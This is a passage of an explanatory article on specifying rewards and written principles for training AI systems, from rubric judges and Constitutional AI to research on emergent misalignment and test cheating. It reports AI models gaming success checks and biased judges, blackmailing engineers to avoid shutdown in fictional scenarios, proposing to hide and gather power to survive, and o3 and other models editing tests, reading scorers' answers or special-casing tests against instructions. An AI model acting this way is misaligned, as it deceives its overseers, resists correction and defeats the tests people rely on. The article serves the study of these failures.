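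As in Leike and colleagues' plan, the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. After training, the researchers made all the red squares immovable, and the agent's success on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%. Training the agent further with the same reward model, now frozen, raised this to 69.3%. On 990 instructions about the positions of blocks, the agent succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on a correct, hand-written reward. Vaguer instructions to build shapes were harder. People judged 92% of the results correct when the grid held only the four blocks the agent needed, but 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

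The reward model was trained on everything the agent did as examples of failure. As the agent improved, more of these examples were actually successes, and the model learned to reject them. In some runs, the agent's performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps. Bahdanau and colleagues prevented this by leaving out of training the three-quarters of the agent's states that the model scored highest. The right proportion depends on the task, because leaving out too many states removes the near misses, which are the most useful training examples.

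Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used sentences only as guidance towards a goal that already had a correct reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, their agent earned 1 for reaching a certain place and nothing on the way. A network trained on 6,870 descriptions of short game clips estimated the probability p that the agent's actions so far matched an instruction, such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". The extra reward at each step was

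γφ(now) − φ(before), where φ = p − (1 − p)

If we ignore the discount factor γ, an agent gains 0.6 by raising p from 0.5 to 0.8, and loses it if p falls back. Because this reward is potential-based, like the one that would have kept the racing boat from circling, it doesn't change the best policy, as Goyal and colleagues proved. A misread instruction can therefore slow the agent down, but it can't make another behaviour a better choice than the intended one.

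Across 15 tasks, the instructions raised the average number of completed episodes from 903 to 1,529. The agent learned significantly faster in 11 tasks and more slowly in one. One instruction for that task was "Jump once then down", but the extra reward had a correlation of 0.51 with moving left and only 0.07 with jumping. This may be because people say "jump" for jumping left, right or straight up.

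No correct reward exists for the accounts department's explanations, so the language has nothing to supplement. If the only reward is the score from the sentence, nothing corrects a misreading of that sentence.

### A language model's preferences in NetHack

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) took its reward from the preferences of a language model, Llama 2. NetHack is a dungeon game that displays short messages, such as "The door opens." The researchers showed Llama 2 pairs of these messages, asked which was better for a player, and trained a reward model on its answers. They then trained agents on this reward, and reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in a game to discourage agents from repeating the same event.

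An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the game score itself. Adding a sentence to Llama 2's prompt also changed how an agent behaved. With "Prefer agents that maximize their gold", the agent collected 106% more gold, and a sentence favouring combat led to 150% more kills.

Another task was to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The game gave a reward of 50 when the oracle appeared next to the agent. An agent trained on this reward alone never found the oracle, according to *Motif*, a summary by Mila, the Quebec research institute where part of the team worked. When the researchers added the reward from Llama 2's preferences, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games, yet almost never went past the first level.

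The agent had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations. It killed and ate the mold. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, so the agent stood next to a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle. The game's check relied on what the agent saw, so it recorded a success.

The faulty reward was the game's own check, not the language reward. The agent had interfered with its own observations, like the household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower. But it was through the language reward that the agent learned to survive long enough to exploit the check. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, because neither reward produced the behaviour alone. A developer who adds a sensible language reward to a flawed test may likewise make the assistant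 better at exploiting the test.

The exploit also depended on the prompt. When the researchers reworded the prompt but kept nearly the same meaning, the agent went down the dungeon to find the real oracle. The new wording changed Llama 2's preferences, which changed the reward and then the agent's behaviour. A designer comparing the two prompts would have had little chance of predicting which one led to the exploit. A more direct remedy was to correct the check so that success during hallucinations no longer counted. Agents still performed well after this change, though they succeeded less often.

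### What the judge adds to the words

Newer systems often use a language model as the judge, which reads the goal and the answer and gives a score. Some judges output only a number, while a *generative reward model* writes a critique first. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one trained to also write its own principles for judging each question. In a preliminary test, the quality of such principles mattered. GPT-4o judged 76.1% of difficult chat comparisons correctly without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. Its accuracy rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct judgements. The weaker model Gemma-2-27B gained more, going from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and 68.0% with the selected ones.

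A *rubric* instead lists the criteria in advance and gives each a weight. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

A rubric for the assistant's explanations might give a weight of 5 to identifying which date was wrong, 3 to listing the affected invoices and 2 to using plain language. An explanation that identifies the date in plain language but omits the invoices would earn 0.7.

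However good the wording is, training receives only the judge's numbers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Even if the developer's sentence is correct, the reward includes every error the judge makes in applying it. As with other verifiers, random errors do little harm, but the policy can learn to exploit systematic ones.

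To observe this, the researchers gave a judge known biases. It added 0.5 to the score of any answer with a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a fixed format or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks with one bias at a time, and the model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner if the feature was already common in good answers, probably because training for quality also made the feature more frequent. In the other two settings, the model may have produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

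The bias could also make the model perform worse. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4 when the judge had no added bias, but lowered it to 36.1 when the judge rewarded self-praise.

### Teaching a weak judge with an expert's comments

If the judge's errors cause the problem, correcting them with an expert's comments might help. Christine Ye and Joe Benton tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. In each case, the judge was based on the same model as the writer. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans, stood in for a human expert with too little time to grade everything. For each sample it graded, the stronger model wrote a detailed critique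 and gave a score out of 100.

Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the maximum and measured the share each cheaper method recovered. When they trained on the weak judge alone, using the expert's grading instructions, the policy soon over-optimised the judge's scores. The best version before the decline recovered 8% of the maximum gain for stories, or about 3 points, and 39% for plans, or about 7 points. Even these gains required the expert to check the policy every 50 to 100 steps to show when to stop.

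The researchers then tried to improve the weak judge in two ways. First, the expert model compared its own gradings with the judge's on ten samples and wrote a rubric to bring the judge's gradings closer to its own. The researchers generated 10 or 20 rubrics at a time and used the three that made the judge agree most closely with the expert. When the expert's score began to fall, they collected new comments and generated new rubrics. Second, they fine-tuned the judge on the expert's full gradings, adding new ones at regular intervals.

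The table shows the share of the possible gain each method recovered. The savings are in expert samples, compared with training directly on the expert's scores.

| Judge | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 8% | 39% |
| With rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer gradings | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
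| Fine-tuned on more gradings | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics were a large improvement over the plain judge for stories but did no better for plans. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance on grading. Revising the rubrics helped little after the first round. By then the policy had trained against an earlier rubric, and its stories soon scored close to the maximum under the new ones too. Putting complete examples of the expert's grading in the judge's prompt worked less well than rubrics, and the policy over-optimised sooner.

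Fine-tuning worked much better, and most of the benefit came from the critiques. For stories, a judge trained on the critiques without their scores recovered about 80% of the gain, the same as a judge trained on both with an equal amount of data. The judge trained on scores alone had as many expert samples as the most successful judge. Each update brought it closer to the expert, but the policy soon over-optimised it and their agreement fell sharply. However, this judge also predicted a number directly, without writing a critique first, so some of the other judges' robustness may have come from reasoning before they scored. The researchers tested the scores-only judge only on stories.

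The comments also had to cover new stories as the policy changed. Ye and Benton restarted training from the original model with judges from different stages of the experiment. Training recovered the full gain with judges that had also learned from later stories, but not with a judge that had learned only from the original model's stories. Agreement with the expert was useful for choosing between similar judges, but in some runs the expert's score fell even though the judge's scores were still positively correlated with the expert's.

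The study covers only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and a real expert's preferences may be harder to learn than a model's. It gives good evidence that words can teach a judge more than scores do. But a policy could still over-optimise against a judge that had learned from words, and the researchers needed a stronger judge to detect this.

### Do rubrics and checklists resist gaming?

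A rubric replaces one broad question, such as how good an answer is, with several narrower ones. This makes judging easier but allows *rubric exploitation*, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes as scoring well on the criteria while violating their spirit.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) provides some of the best evidence in favour of narrower questions. A language model wrote a separate checklist for each of 130,000 user requests by looking for ways that sample answers could fail. A judge scored answers on each item, with the help of a program where possible, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then learned to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers. This was the only method tested that improved results on all five benchmarks. On one of them, checklist training raised the share of answers that met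 every constraint in a request from 71.4% to 75.3%. Training with either of two learned reward models lowered it, to 69.5% and 70.4%, and training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it to 70.3%. On a benchmark of general helpfulness, however, one of the reward models had a win rate of 44.8%, against 36.2% for the checklists.

This is a mild test of gaming because the model learned from a fixed set of answers written before training, so it couldn't try a new trick and earn a reward for it. Even so, in early experiments the models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added to every checklist a requirement that the answer address the request directly and leave out irrelevant material.

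*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The model could find new tricks because it wrote new answers throughout training. At regular intervals, the paper measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

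The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or gave related content instead of the specific claim. For example, a criterion might require the coding assistant to explain both the leap-year rule and its exception for years such as 1900. If the judge accepts the rule alone, the assistant learns to leave out the exception.

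A stronger judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. When judging by the rubric, the panel preferred answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely cause in the rubrics, where 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a particular fact or advice to see a doctor, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving out something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong, which is also why Yudkowsky's user couldn't make a wish safe by adding exceptions. This explanation rests on correlations, and the panel of models may have its own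 biases, but it describes an expression error that a better judge would not fix.

A written rubric makes some kinds of monitoring possible. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the same answers were without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the judge's own score kept rising. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, without paying for a stronger judge.

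Designers can also make a rubric harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends using criteria that a program can check wherever possible, and showing the judge only the information it needs for each one. Many rubrics also contain general criteria such as "well-organized", and a model that learns to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary can satisfy them on every question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly ignored 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick was always rewarded. They scored all the answers to a question at that step on the same remaining criteria, which kept the scores comparable.

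Some criteria overlap, so a trick may still earn a reward when one of them is dropped. If two criteria are nearly the same and each is dropped independently half the time, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raises the chance of losing both to 50% and improved the results further.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much, to check the trained model's answers on separate benchmarks. With the full rubric, Sonnet's score for the model on science questions peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points. With half of the criteria dropped at each step, the score fell by 16.4 points. Late in both runs, the model was earning about 95% of the available reward on its training questions.

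Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues trained a model on a single learned score for comparison, so it remains unclear whether rubrics delay over-optimisation, though they don't prevent it. A better description of the goal, or a judge that applies it more accurately, can improve the reward, but the policy still learns from the score and can exploit the score's errors.

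## Do written principles generalise better than scores and examples?

A rubric lists what to look for in one kind of answer, but written principles have to guide a model in situations their writers never considered. A company that tells its coding assistant "never edit a test to make it pass" also doesn't want it to delete the test or change a setting so that the test never runs. Whether the assistant extends the principle to these cases may depend on how developers use the principles. They can use them to produce scores or examples of good answers, or as a text for the model to learn.

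### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used written principles to train a chat model at Anthropic without any human labels of harmful answers. They started with a model that people had trained only to be helpful, so it also helped with harmful requests. They wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm for each of the method's two stages. Steps 1 to 3 below are the first stage, and steps 4 to 6 are the second.

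1. **Critique.** The model answers a request designed to provoke harm. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. A prompt based on a randomly chosen principle then asks what is wrong with the answer, and the model replies that it invades the neighbour's privacy.
2. **Revision.** The model rewrites its answer, now advising against the hack. It goes through four rounds of critique and revision, with a new random principle each time.
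3. **Fine-tuning.** A pretrained model learns to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. **AI preferences.** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request. A second model reads both with one of the principles and estimates the probability that each is the better answer.
5. **Reward model.** A reward model learns to score answers from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
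6. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model trains on the reward model's scores.

Before step 4, a principle leads to a written criticism and a written correction, which the model imitates. In step 4, a request to choose the less harmful answer produces a probability, such as 0.8, instead of text. The reward model learns from that number without the principle in its input, and the final model receives only a score.

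Human raters found the final model less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers. The written critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised their answers about as well without them.

Like the language judges in the previous section, the reward model could be over-optimised. With too much training, the chat model became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help. When the judging model reasoned before choosing, it nearly always gave its choice a probability close to 100%, and training on these probabilities led to more extreme answers. Limiting them to between 40% and 60% worked better.

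### One principle or many?

If a model can work out what a general principle implies, developers may not need a long list of specific ones. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, using two reward models trained on the same questions and answers. For the first, a model judged the answers using principles about five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. For the second, it used nine variations on the idea of doing what is best for humanity.

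The general principle worked nearly as well for some traits. It did worst on statements in which an AI insisted on having its own identity. On these, the reward model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to what is good for humanity. The general principle also seemed to work only in their largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters.

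They then trained chat models on the scores. One question was what the model would do if other people might take away something essential to its survival. A model trained with the original constitution suggested hiding it and building power to deter others. A model trained with the general principle and human judgements of helpfulness replied that it would not use deceptive or harmful means merely to survive. Human raters judged this model almost as harmless overall as the one trained with the original constitution, although the general principle did not mention ordinary harms such as insults or illegal advice.

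A general principle can cover harms that nobody listed, while specific principles give finer control. The general principle also leaves more of the interpretation of what is best for humanity to the model, which Kundu and colleagues consider a significant drawback. Their experiment compares two ways of wording a reward, because both sets of principles reached the chat models as scores.

### Teaching a model the text

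A model trained on scores derived from a document may never learn what the document contains. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the text directly. Developers put the relevant safety policy in a reasoning model's prompt and have the model reason about a request before answering. They then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and the answer. To reproduce the reasoning without seeing the policy, the model has to learn what the policy requires.

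Reinforcement learning comes next, using scores from a reward model that has access to the policy. The reward model still converts language into a number, but the trained model can also recall the policy and apply it to a new request. In one example, a user asked in a simple cipher how to pay for a website without the police tracing the payment. OpenAI's o1 model decoded the message, reasoned that the policy prohibited helping people break the law, and refused. A coding assistant trained this way could recall the rule about editing tests and consider whether changing a setting would defeat the rule's purpose.

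OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that looked suspicious. It also reports strong generalisation to unfamiliar safety situations. But o1 was trained to reason at length and GPT-4o was not, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from learning the written principles.

### Do reasons matter more than actions?

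In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared examples of good behaviour with examples that also explain the reasons for it. They wanted to correct a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, a model working as an agent sometimes acted unethically to protect itself or its goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

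The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. This reduced misconduct only to 15%. They then generated new answers using a prompt with extra instructions, such as an instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still resisted temptation in the new answers, but it discussed its values and obligations more often. Training on these answers reduced misconduct to about 3%.

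| Training examples | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

This suggests that the reasons mattered, but they may not explain the whole difference, because the most successful instructions also told the model to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people.

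The advice conversations in the last row are further from the test. In each one, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant helps the user think it through. The assistant does not face this choice itself and has no tools. Yet these conversations worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the test. The most important step in preparing them was to have Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document of principles for the model, and rewrite the answer to fit. Without this step, misconduct was 19%.

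A wider automated audit gives better evidence of generalisation than the original tests. Training on the good behaviour alone reduced misconduct in those tests but not in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas resembling those in the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

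The coding assistant might therefore learn less from thousands of examples of leaving tests alone than from a smaller number of conversations about why a company relies on its tests. However, a developer ran these experiments on its own models, and nearly all the test scenarios concern dramatic misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

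### Principles before examples

Examples can also be consistent with more than one principle. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to resolve this ambiguity in *Model Spec Midtraining* by teaching the principles first. Their method adds a stage between pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. During this *midtraining*, the model is trained on many computer-written documents that discuss its *model specification*, which describes how it should behave.

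In the first test, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were trained on different documents, then on identical conversations expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other's as a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

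Rewarding an agent for finding a yellow diagonal line in a maze left the same kind of ambiguity, because the goal could have been either the colour or the shape. In the cheese experiment, documents resolved this kind of ambiguity before training on the examples began.

Li and colleagues then wrote a specification about self-preservation and the danger of letting goals justify harmful means. They tested models acting as company email agents that discovered they might be replaced. The table compares their method with fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning about the specification, as in the first stage of deliberative alignment.

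| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples came close to this result alone. The documents also greatly reduced the number of examples needed, by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5-32B. But with up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct without the documents. The test may have been too easy to show any remaining difference. Although the examples were simple conversations, the specification directly addressed the motives the test was designed to provoke, so the model did not have to extend the principles far.

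Li and colleagues compared explaining a specification's rules with adding more of them. Their three specifications shared the same five core rules. One contained only those rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one divided them into subrules until it was as long as the explained version. Both longer versions reduced misconduct, but the explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reasoning appeared 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For example, a coding assistant told only not to edit tests might argue that it is allowed to delete one. That argument is harder to make if the assistant is also told that people need the tests to find wrong invoices.

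Not all documents about good behaviour have such an effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment with a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well, another on documents about AIs that behaved badly, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first copy did best and the second did worst. In more realistic tests of agents, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

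OpenAI's documents were stories about AIs choosing between actions. They did not teach a specification, and the later training contained no examples of the model following one. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning reinforced what the documents had explained.

### Can a score generalise as widely?

These experiments mainly compare explanations with examples, or training with and without documents, and don't compare principles with reward. Kutasov and colleagues used fine-tuning in most of their experiments because it is quicker, but they report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same kinds of dilemma with suitable rewards. The content of the training may therefore matter more than whether it uses examples or scores.

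In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that rewards can generalise. They devoted 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning to realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about risk. They trained a second model with the same amount of computation on ordinary data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

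In another run, all of the additional conversations were about health. Training on their scores still improved the model on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests for deception and reward hacking in code, even though the model had not first read documents about good character.

But the scores came from written criteria. In one conversation, a user asked about a study that the assistant had cited but the user couldn't find. The criteria required the assistant to retract the claim, avoid inventing another source, and give only evidence that the user could check. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore show that written criteria can generalise widely when they are turned into a reward. Their comparison model received ordinary reinforcement learning and no written principles, so we still don't know whether the same principles would work better as explanations or as scores.

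### When a later reward teaches something else

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether principles learned early in training control what a model later learns from a flawed reward. The test case was *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly. For example, a model that learns to cheat on programming tests may become more willing to deceive users or blackmail someone.

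One remedy is an *inoculation prompt*, which describes the cheating as acceptable during training. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer conflicts with how a good assistant should behave in that setting. Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could have the same effect in advance. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. They then trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could earn the reward by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected answers into its code.

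The documents seemed to work, in that the model spoke more favourably about reward hacking, defended this view in debates, and was more approving of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, while five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with an inoculation prompt instead of the documents also cheated, but they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

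A further experiment suggests why the documents failed. Jose and Stastny trained the model on documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, a connection the model did not already make. After learning to cheat, the model gave more answers based on consequences. Documents could create a new connection, but they did not remove the one between cheating and general misconduct that the model had probably learned in pretraining. They may even have strengthened it.

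This fits the cheese experiment, where documents connected two largely unrelated things. It also means that asking a model about its principles is a poor way to predict what later rewards will teach it. The experiment used one model, one set of programming tasks and fewer documents than a large developer might use, so a larger attempt could succeed. The inoculation prompt may not always work either. Jose and Stastny note that another team found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models it tested.

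### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Even when a remedy appears to work, the misbehaviour may survive in particular contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three remedies for emergent misalignment: inoculation prompts, mixing bad training examples with harmless ones, and training on harmless examples afterwards. All three greatly reduced or eliminated misconduct on standard questions, but it could return when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the bad examples.

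In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20% of the examples contained insecure computer code. The model gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% were harmful when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code.

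An inoculation prompt could itself become a cue for misconduct. Prompts with a similar form also triggered misconduct, including some with the opposite meaning. Suppose developers train the coding assistant with a note saying that writing in the expected answers is fine for this exercise. A customer's note that begins the same way but forbids the practice might then trigger it, because the model would be responding to the note's form rather than its meaning.

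Dubiński and colleagues found less of this problem when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, but neither change eliminated it. Their experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't establish that inoculation prompts leave the same cues behind in reinforcement learning. They do show that the problem can remain even when a model's answers to standard questions show no sign of it.

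### When the document itself is unclear

Written principles may not reliably state what their authors want. They can contain the same conflicts and gaps as a single instruction, and a longer document has more principles that can conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) searched for such problems by generating more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, a manager asked for a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing would definitely halve costs. The researchers compared how strongly 12 models' answers favoured each value, and found substantial disagreement in more than 70,000 cases.

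They then checked five OpenAI models against the company's published specification, using three other models as judges. When the five models gave similar answers, all five answers broke the specification in 0.7% of cases. When their answers differed most, this rose to 9.7%. If very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. For example, the specification tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricts information that could cause harm. If a request could be for legitimate research or for something dangerous, answering and refusing may each break one of these principles.

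In other cases, the specification was too vague to distinguish a good answer from a poor one. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges found all of the answers acceptable.

The judges often disagreed as well. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. Their *Fleiss' kappa*, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The specification's requirement of factual accuracy doesn't settle which judge was right.

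These disagreements matter for training because two judges that read the same principle differently will reward different behaviour. They can also show the document's writers which passages need a clearer definition or another example. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) says that OpenAI revises its specification as it finds cases that need more guidance.

A model may not follow a principle even when the principle is clear. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested developers' models against the developers' own published principles, using a model from the same developer as the judge. The highest compliance rates were 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. These figures come from older models and from questions designed to test each principle, so they don't measure how often violations occur in ordinary use. Google's models were also tested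 against rules written for Sparrow, an earlier research system.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's document into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197. It uses long conversations designed to put a model under pressure, and separately searches for single questions that produce a violation, because the conversations miss some of the simpler failures.

A low score can also mean that the judge has misunderstood the principle. Under one part of OpenAI's specification, models should help prevent imminent harm, but give only general advice and acknowledge their lack of expertise. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, several models gave instructions for CPR in an emergency. The judges marked these answers as violations because they were too specific, although CPR could have prevented the imminent harm. If developers used those judgements as a reward, they would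 train models to withhold such instructions.

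## Which does an agent follow when the instruction and the reward disagree?

A model trained to withhold CPR instructions would have been rewarded for breaking a written principle. The coding assistant can face the same kind of conflict. Suppose the developer asks for a date function that follows the real calendar, but one automated test wrongly expects 29 days in February 1900. No correct function can pass that test. The assistant can follow the request and report the faulty test, or it can add a special case for 1900 to pass it.

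Passing the test would earn the assistant a reward during training, but it usually earns nothing after release. If the assistant games the test anyway, it does so because of habits or beliefs it already has. Most experiments on this question use finished models, so they show the effects of past training, not how a model responds to a reward it is receiving.

### Cheating against instructions

Some of the best early evidence comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and o3 wrote code that searched the running scoring program for the correct answer and returned it. The code also interfered with the timer so the program seemed to finish almost instantly. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out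 of 10.

In another task, o3 had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. METR added one of four instructions to the task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. With the fourth instruction, which presented the work as helping scientists and having real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. METR thinks the model could probably tell that this story was contrived.

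Together, these results suggest a pursuit error. If o3 had misunderstood what people wanted, a clearer instruction should have helped, and o3 should have defended its plan when asked. But the two results come from different tasks, and on some other tasks o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user intended. A model may also recognise a problem only when someone asks about it.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a similar mixture in newer models. AISI gives models cybersecurity tasks with rules about what they may attack. Every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for a solution. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some said the actions were allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.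 In other cases, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead.

How often a model cheats depends heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks, but cheating was more than 43 times as common on another. The tasks in the second collection were harder, and o3 could also read the entire scoring program. Seeing the program may have made it easier to exploit and drawn attention to that option.

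### When the tests contradict the request

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately created conflicts between instructions and tests. They took existing programming tasks and either changed one expected answer or added a test that contradicted another. For example, a test might require a prime-checking function to classify 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the written specification and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions.

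GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one set, which was based on realistic repairs to large software projects. It passed 2.9% of short programming problems altered in the same way.

The models also cheated in different ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, although the instructions prohibited this. OpenAI's models more often got around the prohibition by writing code that recognised a particular test, returned an object that compared as equal to anything, or counted calls so that it could give two different answers to the same input.

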